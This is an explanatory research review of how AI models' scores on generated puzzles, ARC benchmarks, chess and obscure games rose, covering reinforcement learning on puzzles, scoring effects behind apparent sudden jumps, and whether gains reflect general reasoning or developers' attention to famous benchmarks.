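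But Xie and colleagues found that this kind of curriculum made little difference for knights and knaves. Their model already solved 40% of the three-person puzzles before training, so it always had enough successes to learn from. Random guessing solves a three-person puzzle one time in eight, but it almost never solves a Sudoku. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports that a model trained on pictures of Sudokus improved on easy and medium puzzles but still struggled with hard ones.

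Partial credit helps when a model can't fully solve even the easiest problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes. The model had to write a small program in an unfamiliar language, and a verifier ran it on several test cases. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the problems in 128 tries at each.

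The model learned nothing when it was rewarded only for perfect programs. Rewarding it for each test case passed helped at first, but the model still wrote almost no perfect programs. The researchers then began training with this partial credit and later switched to rewarding only perfect programs. The model solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

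A model can also learn the basics by imitation before reinforcement learning starts. Maniparambil and colleagues began this way because their model had almost no ability to solve the puzzles. Chen and colleagues' model learned a simple arithmetic game without examples, but on Light Up, a harder grid puzzle, training on a mixture of tasks failed unless the model had first seen solutions. *Reasoning Core* (2026) instead describes training on generated tasks and their answers before broader language training, so that a model has some relevant skill from the start.

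Researchers sometimes drop puzzles on which training stalls. The SynLogic team removed eight tasks from its easier set because the 7B model still solved none of them after training. The model's rise from 2.8% to 44.4% therefore excludes these tasks, although all of them had working verifiers.

### Which developers train on generated puzzles?

MiniMax, a Chinese company that helped to create SynLogic, gave the clearest early account of training a model on generated puzzles. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on the company's reasoning model, lists about 53,000 generated puzzles from 41 tasks, alongside nearly 50,000 mathematics problems and 30,000 competitive programming problems. The team made the puzzles harder as the model improved. When the team later trained the model to write longer answers, it used less synthetic reasoning data because the model's responses to that data had become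 repetitive and made training unstable.

The ByteDance Enigmata team's experiment with Seed1.5-Thinking dates from May 2025, a month before the MiniMax report. It shows that a major developer was testing puzzles as training data for a large model, but the team made the version with the added puzzles for comparison.

NVIDIA's disclosures suggest a later start. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (December 2025) lists mathematics, science, programming and several other training areas, but not puzzles. The list ends with "and more", so NVIDIA may already have used them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) lists Reasoning Gym among the sources for a larger model, which trained on 21 environments in total. NVIDIA had thus adopted the library within a year of its release.

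*TRON* (2026) extends the method to images with 520 environments that generate visual problems and check the answers. *GlyphBench* (2026) uses Reasoning Gym as a test to compare a model trained on games with versions trained on mathematics and code.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with the strongest models, have not published comparable lists of their training environments, so outsiders can't tell whether they use generated puzzles, which ones, or since when. Even a published list shows only which sources a developer used. To measure how much the puzzles contributed, outsiders would also need results for the same model trained without them, as in the Enigmata experiment.

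### Does training create new skills?

Critics argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using abilities it already has. The best-known case for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had only a few tries at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when given many tries. The study also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning.

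Suppose a base model solves a puzzle in 1 of every 200 tries and a trained model solves it in 9 of every 10. If each model gets one try, the trained model appears to have a new skill, but if each gets 1,000 tries, both will almost certainly solve the puzzle.

The factory puzzles are the best counterexample. Before training, Qwen3-4B failed all 128 tries at each of the 100 test problems, or about 12,800 tries in total. After training, it solved nearly all of the problems. The earlier failures don't prove that success was impossible, since a model with a success rate of 0.005% could easily have the same record. But the improvement is so large that it is hard to describe as better use of an existing skill.

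Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained models to simplify logical expressions step by step. The models first became more reliable at single steps, then learned to combine several into one valid shortcut, which they reused on other problems. After similar training, Qwen3-4B could solve problems within 16 tries that it had rarely solved in 1,024 tries before training. On this account, reinforcement learning builds a new method from basic steps the base model can already perform.

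The results from the chest puzzles support both sides. The models learned to switch to the hammer only if some of their early attempts at switching had succeeded, as the critics would expect. But once a model had learned to switch for some obstacles, it also switched for others, including one on which it had never tried the correct tool during training.

Training can also narrow the range of approaches a model tries. In the experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning made the model 70–80% less likely to propose a tentative idea or abandon a failed one on hard mathematics problems, though it solved more of them. This could explain why some base models catch up with trained ones when given many tries.

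The two views differ less for forecasting than they seem to, because both imply that a model's score on a puzzle can jump once somebody trains it on that puzzle, and that the jump depends on what the model can already do, at least occasionally or in part. A forecaster would therefore want to know how often a model solves a puzzle when given a thousand tries, as well as when given one, since one of two models that both score 0% on a standard test may be much closer to learning the puzzle than the other.

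## How much of the suddenness comes from scoring and the choice of benchmarks?

Some of the suddenness comes from how testers measure progress. All-or-nothing scoring, benchmarks designed to defeat current models and long gaps between releases make steady progress look abrupt. But these effects can't explain how fast scores rose on the first ARC puzzles in 2024. On one set of generated logic puzzles, the jump shrinks but doesn't disappear when models get partial credit.

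### How small errors add up

A Sudoku with 31 clues has 50 empty cells. If a model fills each cell correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole grid correctly with probability *p*⁵⁰. Likewise, a chess player who chooses a legal move with probability *p* gets through 40 moves without an illegal one with probability *p*⁴⁰. The last column of the table allows one illegal attempt per game, as the Lichess Classical list does.

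| Accuracy per cell or move | Sudoku solved (50 cells) | No illegal move in 40 | At most one illegal move in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 95% | 8% | 13% | 40% |
| 99% | 61% | 67% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 96% | 99.9% |

When a model's accuracy per cell rises from 50% to 90%, it still solves only about one Sudoku in 200. A rise from 95% to 99% is a tenth as large, but it increases the share of solved Sudokus from 8% to 61%. A tester who counts only solved grids therefore misses most of the progress and then sees a sudden jump.

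This effect probably explains part of the rise in chess ratings. On the Lichess Classical list, 92.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's first attempts at a move were legal, compared with 99.7% of Gemini 3 Pro's. If illegal moves were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro would get through 40 moves without forfeiting in about 21% of games, and Gemini 3 Pro in 99%. Gemini 3 Pro also chose better moves, so legality accounts for only some of the 1,600-point gap in their ratings.

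Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how long a task a model can complete. With accuracy *p* per step, the length at which it succeeds with probability *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance on a task of 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore lets a model complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

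### Errors are not independent

Independence between errors is a poor assumption for Sudoku. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on 1.8 million Sudokus. It filled 94.23% of the empty cells correctly, and the puzzles had at least 50 empty cells on average. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 5% of the puzzles, but it solved 87.18%. In the one puzzle in eight that it failed, nearly half of the empty cells must have been wrong on average. The model can't erase a digit, so an early mistake leads to more.

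*Speed is Confidence* (2026) reports a different kind of failure in a network similar to TRM. The network's failed Sudokus typically had 78 to 80 of the 81 cells right, with related errors in a single row or box. Under pass-or-fail scoring, these near misses and Shah and colleagues' ruined grids both count simply as failures.

Studies of longer tasks have found success rates both higher and lower than they would be if errors at each step were independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on chains of software operations. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single operations. With independent errors, it would have completed about 35% of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap exists because the test doesn't check every intermediate step. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), success fell faster with length than it would with independent errors, from an average of 76.3% on short tasks to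 52.1% on very long ones.

These results are compatible because clustered errors leave more attempts free of mistakes at a given average accuracy, but accuracy itself can fall when a task gets longer. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) asked two open reasoning models to carry out either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same first steps when the task was longer, partly because the prompt contained longer lists.

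Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy also falls because models make more mistakes when the conversation already contains some. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of those answering without a chain of thought fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Planting wrong totals in the conversation made later answers less accurate. This happened with larger models too, but not with reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps in a single turn without a chain of thought, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100.

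Reasoning models therefore changed how errors accumulate, as well as how often they occur. A jump in the share of long tasks solved can reflect both this real change and the effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

Success rates at different lengths can't fully separate these effects. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a baseline in which an agent has the same risk of failing for each minute the task would take a person, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Later analyses suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao showed that the same success rates can arise even if the risk within each task is constant or rising, because some tasks of a given length are harder than others.

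### The debate over "emergent abilities"

Researchers had already argued about sudden jumps in ability as models get larger. Jason Wei, who later proposed verifier's law, was the lead author of a 2022 paper on the subject, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues). The paper defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 scored 1% with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

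Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of score creates many of these jumps. If a correct answer requires *L* tokens, each of which the model gets right with probability *p*, accuracy is roughly *p* to the power *L*. The addition scores correspond to accuracies per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%, if an answer has three digits and errors are independent. The largest model has 13 times as many weights as the middle one, so the rise from 43% to 93% is no longer a leap.

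Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used many more test problems, they found that the small models could solve a few. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. They also created apparent jumps in image recognition by requiring a network to classify several images in a row correctly. But they acknowledged that errors are not really independent, and they did not claim that genuine jumps are impossible.

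Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can make gradual gains look like emergence, but they called this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) adds that partial credit can also mislead. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong, but its sum is off by 7,000.

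Later experiments found jumps that don't depend on how answers are scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability models assigned to the right answer on two sets of exam questions. This probability also began to rise only after the models' prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain level.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. When researchers trained the same network many times from different random starting points, the runs split into successes and failures, even under a continuous score. According to Berti and colleagues, the chance of success rose smoothly with size. A single training run can therefore jump while the average over many runs improves gradually. The chest puzzles showed a similar split, with most runs learning to switch tools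 for every obstacle or for none.

Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that compared thousands of finished open models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp jump in performance on any of them as model size increased. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

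This debate is mostly about models that differ in size. The models in the puzzle and game record also differ in how they were trained and how long they could reason, so we have more reason to expect real jumps.

### What partial credit shows

Generated puzzles provide the best data on how much the scoring matters. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and what each person drinks. They scored both whole grids and single cells, and grouped the puzzles by the number of candidate solutions, from under a thousand to over 10 billion.

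| Score | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grids, all puzzles | 31.7% | 81.0% | 49.3 |
| Single cells, all puzzles | 50.3% | 78.7% | 28.4 |
| Whole grids, small puzzles | 80.0% | 97.2% | 17.2 |
| Whole grids, medium | 19.6% | 92.1% | 72.5 |
| Whole grids, large | 2.5% | 78.0% | 75.5 |
| Whole grids, extra large | 0.5% | 42.5% | 42.0 |

Partial credit cuts the gain by about two-fifths, but 28 points is still a large improvement between an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model released the same year. (o1's score for cells is lower than its score for grids, presumably because the large puzzles it failed contain more cells.)

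GPT-4o could also solve some puzzles that it missed on a single try. When Lin and colleagues collected 128 answers per puzzle, at least one was correct for 69.1% of the puzzles, close to the 71.4% that o1-preview solved in one try. But on the extra-large puzzles, GPT-4o reached only 7.0% even with 128 tries, compared with 17.0% for o1-preview. Much of the reasoning models' advantage on easier puzzles was therefore greater reliability, but they could also solve some of the hardest puzzles, which GPT-4o hardly ever did.

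All-or-nothing scoring didn't hide progress on Sudoku up to 2024. Shah and colleagues gave 3,000 puzzles to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither solved any, and they got only 9.5% and 10.2% of the cells right, about what random digits would achieve. Cell-level scores for the models of late 2026 would show whether progress since 2024 has been gradual, but nobody seems to have published them.

Shah and colleagues' own experiment shows a jump even when the network gets partial credit for each correct cell. When they trained it to fill cells from the top left to the bottom right, it got 58.64% of the cells right and solved 7.2% of the puzzles. When they kept the same rules and verifier but changed the training examples to start with the easiest cells, as a person would, these figures rose to 94.23% and 87.18%.

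Partial credit is less useful for ARC and chess. In an ARC grid, a wrong rule can produce many wrong cells or hardly any, so the number of correct cells is a poor measure of how close the model was to finding the right rule. Chess already has a graded score, the Elo rating, but forfeits for illegal moves distort low ratings.

### Benchmarks designed to start near zero

The low scores at the start of each ARC series are partly by design. Chollet and colleagues say they build tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, then revise the benchmark as AI improves. In December 2024 Chollet said that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create such tasks any more. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between people and machines "a moving target" that requires new versions.

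Scores on a benchmark built this way start near zero, and its designers replace it once models approach 100%. A series of such benchmarks will look like a succession of leaps even if models improve steadily. The size of each leap also depends on the release date. If the foundation had published ARC-AGI-3 in late July 2026 instead of March, the best score at launch would have been about 30%, and the rise to September would have attracted much less attention.

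The *ZebraLogic* results show how much the choice of difficulty matters. Between the same two models, accuracy rose modestly on the small puzzles, from 80% to 97%, but went from almost zero to 78% on the large ones. People would probably have discussed a benchmark of only large puzzles much more than one of only small puzzles.

Puzzles that models fail to solve also become better known. A list of puzzles that models surprisingly couldn't solve would include Sudoku but not norinori, the shading puzzle that GPT-5.2 always solved in Waugh's tests. The list would therefore overstate how often models fail at checkable puzzles.

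Choosing benchmarks that are hard for AI explains why scores start low, but not how long they stay low. The designers wanted all three ARC sets to be hard for AI, yet language models scored poorly on the first for years and on the third for only months.

### Why steady progress can look S-shaped

Any score that runs from 0% to 100% has to flatten out at both ends. One way to correct for this is to use odds, the ratio of successes to failures. If a model starts at 1% and its odds double every month, its score reaches 7% after three months, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. The scores form an S-shaped curve over time, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout.

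Early progress is hard to see on a small test. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles, so a model with a 0.5% chance of solving each one would score zero more than half the time.

Infrequent releases make gradual progress look sudden. If a company improves a model steadily for six months and then releases it, six months of progress seem to arrive in a day. The best Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly quadrupled in 15 days in July 2026, but the two models responsible came from different companies, which had worked on them for much longer. A new harness can also cause a jump in scores without a new model, as the Provider Adapter did for GPT-6 Astra.

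### Which jumps remain after these corrections?

The change of pace on the first ARC set is real. GPT-4o scored 5% in May 2024, and the released version of o3, which OpenAI says was not trained on ARC, scored 53% eleven months later. The odds of solving a puzzle doubled a little over four times. If progress had been equally fast during the four years between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, GPT-3 would have solved only about one puzzle in 12 million. Such a low average is hard to believe for a set that includes some very easy puzzles. Gaps between releases don't explain the difference either, since OpenAI released several models during those four years.

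The rise on ARC-AGI-3 also remains fast after a rough correction for its scoring. The benchmark squares a player's efficiency, which makes early scores look especially low. Taking the square root of the best Standard scores changes 0.5% and 62.7% to about 7% and 79%, or between five and six doublings of the odds in less than six months. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 took 15 months to rise from under 3% to 92.5%, or one doubling of the odds every seven or eight weeks. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was therefore faster, though by less than the raw scores suggest.

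The evidence for a sudden rise in chess is weaker. A model that makes fewer illegal moves can go from a long series of forfeits to finished games, and the ratings of the best models had almost levelled off by late 2026.

Differences between tasks with the same scoring are the most reliable part of the record. Norinori and Sudoku both require a solver to get every cell right, and Waugh tested GPT-5.2 on both at the same time. Strict scoring and the timing of releases therefore can't explain why the model solved three times as many of one as of the other.

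## Did models improve at reasoning in general, or at the benchmarks developers noticed?

Models probably improved both at reasoning in general and at the benchmarks developers noticed. The models that made the big gains on ARC-AGI-3 also did better at private and obscure games that developers had little reason to train for. But their gains were much smaller on the test most similar to ARC-AGI-3.

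A sister task, which resembles a famous benchmark but has received little attention, can help separate the two explanations. Its scores should rise more slowly than the famous benchmark's if developers worked on that benchmark specifically, and about as fast if models became better at reasoning in general. Gains are more informative than raw scores here, because a test on which every model scores low may simply be harder.

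### A private relative of ARC-AGI-3

The closest match is Witness, a set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning of Fleet AI. The player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. If a path breaks a rule, the game rejects the path and highlights the cells where it broke the rule. Witness runs on ARC-AGI-3's software and uses the same kind of efficiency score, but its test games are private.

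In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, twenty times as much as Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a far smaller gain over Opus 4.8 on Witness, where Opus 5 scored 43.4, in a statistical tie with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move on a game built from common puzzle mechanics, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data for this genre, but said Witness couldn't show what data Anthropic had used.

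Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. He said a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. By then the two disagreed mainly about how broad the gain was. Kamradt said that judging this would take detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks.

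In September, *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 18 models on 17 private games of 20 levels each. Each model played every game five times, and a run ended at the first level the model failed to solve within 300 actions. A score of 100 means playing about as efficiently as members of Ning's team who didn't know the rules. Opus 5 scored 30.6, compared with 43.4 in July, presumably because the games or settings had changed.

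| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels | Witness runs finished (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 22.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% | 36.4 | 8.3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 9.4 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 11.3 | 10 |

Over all 20 levels, the five models rank in the same order as on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored six times as much as Opus 4.8, compared with about 40 times as much on ARC-AGI-3. The top three models are close enough that their order could be luck, but their lead over the other two is clear. The first five levels alone would suggest a benchmark-specific gain, because Astra scored only five points more than Opus 4.8 on them and well below Fable 5.

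Neither Witness score is a perfect match for ARC-AGI-3. The 20-level score is calculated more similarly, since ARC-AGI-3 also counts every level. But Ning and colleagues designed the later Witness levels mainly to test planning on larger boards under rules the player has already learned, so the five-level score better measures how well a model works out rules.

Astra's results were very uneven. The ten runs it finished account for 200 of the 389 levels it solved. It averaged 2.5 levels in the other 75 runs, while Fable 5 averaged 4.5 in its own unfinished runs. Astra seems to have either understood a game completely or got stuck early.

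Ning and colleagues also tested models with the rules stated in the prompt. On eight public games, this raised Astra's score from 63.7 to 98.6 and Opus 5's from 59.9 to 97.8. General advice of the same length added only four or five points. Both models could play very well once they knew the rules, and their main difficulty was discovering them. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test that skill, yet Astra had nearly completed the benchmark with its developer's preferred settings.

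### How much of the gap comes from the harness?

The tests may have underrated the newest models. Opus 5 was limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, while Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran at maximum effort. Astra received its own written rules and a record of recent attempts, but apparently not its hidden reasoning from earlier calls. Keeping such reasoning between calls had made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

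The format of the board also matters. Ning and colleagues normally gave models a tidy text version with a legend. When they supplied the raw 64-by-64 grid, Opus 4.8's score fell from 22.8 to 11.0, but Opus 5's hardly changed. In a minimal harness similar to ARC-AGI-3's, Opus 4.8 scored 3.3 and Opus 5 scored 11.3.

| Test conditions | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness, full harness | 22.8 | 30.6 | 1.3 |
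| Witness, raw grid | 11.0 | 30.3 | 2.8 |
| Witness, minimal harness | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 1.5% | 30.2% | 20 |

Some of Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 probably came from reading raw grids better, a skill the full Witness harness didn't require. But even in the minimal harness, Opus 5 improved far less than on ARC-AGI-3, although ratios between scores near zero are unreliable.

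*DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, provides further evidence that the grids were an obstacle. It recreated five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although in March it had scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, and a short string removes much of the spatial reasoning. But the result suggests that a model from before the big rise could already discover many such rules when the game was easy to read.

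Letting models run code changed the scores more than switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 did. In Prime-Agent, an open-source harness, Opus 4.8 scored 59.9 on the private Witness games and Opus 5 scored 68.1, with only two runs per game for each model. Both models relied heavily on programs that searched for valid paths. When Ning and colleagues gave credit only for moves the models had worked out without such programs, the scores fell to 0.1 and 4.4. These figures probably understate the models' own ability, because excluding one level also removed the credit for every later level in that run.

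### How developers can beat a private test without seeing it

Keeping a test private doesn't stop developers from generating millions of similar puzzles and training a model on its own checked solutions. The model may then have already practised most of the ideas in the test, even if no private puzzle has leaked.

How well this works depends on the variety of the puzzles. Suppose each puzzle combines a few ideas from a stock of 200, such as "fill the enclosed areas" and "recolour the largest shape". If a developer generates *N* puzzles at random and there are *M* possible combinations, the share that appears at least once in training is about 1 − e^(−*N*/*M*).

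| Ideas per puzzle | Possible combinations | Covered by 1 million puzzles | Covered by 10 million puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,900 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 1.3 million | 53% | 99.95% |
| 4 | 65 million | 1.5% | 14% |

A developer could therefore cover simple puzzles almost completely, but would leave gaps among more complex ones. Real puzzle designers don't work from a fixed list of ideas, so the table only illustrates how quickly the number of combinations grows.

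The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened with both sets of grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes preparing for particular games from preparing for the whole format, for example by training on many lookalike games. The foundation wants its official scores to exclude both as far as possible. It can refuse to use a custom harness, but it tests commercial models through the companies' services and can't inspect the models' training data.

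The foundation came to see overlap between public and private puzzles as a weakness of ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public puzzles for every private one. It therefore protects ARC-AGI-3 mainly by keeping most of the games private and unlike the public ones.

The evidence that commercial models were trained on ARC data comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which colour each digit stood for, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's colour code. A model that assigned ten colour names to the ten digits at random would get both right one time in 90. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data.

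The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so the model could have learned the code in ordinary pretraining, and its familiarity with the code doesn't prove targeted training. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues think such familiarity helps models solve ARC puzzles, but they say they can't measure how much it helps or tell whether the familiarity was intentional.

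The evidence that targeted training explains Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 is circumstantial. The Decoder points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

### Did models improve at other unfamiliar tests?

Honkaku is a style of detective fiction that gives the reader every clue needed to solve the crime. *A benchmark for honkaku (本格) deduction* tests models on 70 cases from a private college-level competition, none of which appear online. Claude Fable 5 solved 24 of them almost completely, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 solved seven each. A gap that large over 70 cases is unlikely to be luck. Each model ran in its developer's own harness, and the two Claude models share a developer, so a difference in harness is also unlikely to explain the gap between them.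 Fable 5 also beat Opus 4.8 on Witness and ARC-AGI-3, and general ability explains better results on all three tests more easily than attention to one benchmark does.

Not every new model did better, though. Opus 4.8 earned an average of 46.0% of the available credit on the mysteries, almost exactly the same as Opus 4.6.

A larger change came in Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. In the research group Epoch AI's version, a player can achieve up to 21 objectives, and the models play repeatedly and may take notes. On 1 July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that the models hardly improved with repetition. They also managed "fatigue" badly. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, which shortens the day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5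 for random play. A strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had seen in training.

About two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than earlier models, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. It exploited a card that lets players avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card less effectively, and the best human tester also relied on it. Epoch AI then banned the card to measure a wider range of skills. The leading models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

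Models have also begun to learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives when it had ten playthroughs instead of two.

These results come from small samples, with five runs per recent model and 13 human testers. Scores also depend on the harness. Summarising the conversation earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points but lowered Fable 5's by 11.9. Still, training aimed at this game is unlikely to explain Astra's leap, because the benchmark had been public for only about two months when Astra came out and was far less famous than ARC.

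Other tests are too small to provide strong evidence. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* describes a text adventure that no model had finished with the author's harness until Opus 5 did. The author had changed the harness the night before, which may explain part of the result. In two of three trials, Fable 5 had already worked out how the game's rotating room functioned, but it never finished the game.

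*LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* tests players on chess, Go and four in a row, and on three games invented for the experiment. Judging by the scores, six players, including GPT-5, humans and a random player, each played every other player once in each game. GPT-5 scored 13 out of 15 in the classic games and 14 out of 15 in the new ones, while the humans scored 14 in the classic games and 9.5 in the new ones. The author had predicted that models would do worse at the new games. GPT-5 could have played those games worse and still won, because its opponents were new to them too.

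Results on altered versions of familiar puzzles support the opposite view. Ning and colleagues cite HardcoreLogic, a benchmark that turns well-known logic puzzles into unusual variants, and report that models did much worse on the variants. This suggests that some of the models' skill depends on having seen the usual version. But a variant can be harder in itself, so a fair comparison would need to show how much worse people do on the variants.

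Chess scores can also stay flat from one model to the next. In February 2026, the newsletter Signal to Noise compared two Claude models on Epoch AI's chess puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 12%, and a Claude Opus model released five months later solved 10%. Signal to Noise argued that if models received no special training in chess, their scores should closely follow their reasoning ability. But with only 100 puzzles, the test could have missed a real improvement of several points.

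Two newer tests are designed more carefully to separate preparation from reasoning. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI generated them in much the same way as its chess puzzles but keeps the game's identity secret to make targeted training harder. If a model improved greatly at the chess puzzles but not at these, training on chess would be a likely reason. *Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) sorts chess positions by how closely they resemble training data, which lets researchers compare recall and reasoning within one game.

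### The case for general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was only slightly higher, at 0.79, for benchmarks in the same category. If each score depended mainly on how much attention developers gave that benchmark, correlations between categories should be much weaker.

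But benchmarks that cover several years exaggerate the agreement, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A rich company can also work on many kinds of task at once, which would raise its models' scores together even if the models had no general skill.

The gains on murder mysteries and Earthborne Rangers are harder to dismiss. A defender of the attention theory could reply that an obscure test may be more familiar to a model than it looks. Epoch AI itself notes that companies now spend billions of dollars on training data, which makes it hard to know what a model's training covers. Practice at long tasks with written notes, for instance, could help with a board game that nobody trained the model to play. But that reply weakens the attention theory, because the skill would have spread well beyond the tasks developers chose.

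### The case for attention

The best argument that developers' attention matters is that models improved much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness. Comparing odds instead of raw scores roughly corrects for the benchmarks' difference in difficulty. From Opus 4.8 to GPT-6 Astra, the odds rose by almost seven doublings on ARC-AGI-3, but by fewer than three on all 20 Witness levels and by less than half a doubling on the first five.

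The harness and the raw grids could account for part of this difference, since they affect some models much more than others. They are a weaker explanation for Astra's result on the first five levels, where it scored nine points lower than Fable 5 with the same harness and text boards. Yet Astra scored about three times as high as Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3. Something in Astra's training seems to have suited ARC-AGI-3 particularly well, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

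### Can attention to one benchmark produce a wider skill?

Ning expects training to start narrow and then broaden. In The Decoder's account, he compared interactive games with programming. Models there first mastered simple benchmarks such as HumanEval, then competitions that are updated frequently, and now work as coding agents. ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known target for interactive reasoning, so he thinks it will receive the most training effort first. As researchers add more unusual cases, models could learn to handle a wider range of problems.

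Ning and colleagues tested this idea on a small scale. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 22 Witness games, rewarding it mainly for each level it solved. Its score on the private games, which use different rules, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also gained an average of 4.1 points on four outside tests, which involved breaking ciphers, discovering physical laws and testing hypotheses. A model with 9 billion weights didn't improve under the same training.

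The training seems to have taught the larger model more about using rules than about discovering them. On the eight public test games, an early version of the trained model scored 15.9 without the rules, compared with 8.0 before training. When the prompt stated the rules, the trained model scored 47.7, compared with 10.1 before training.

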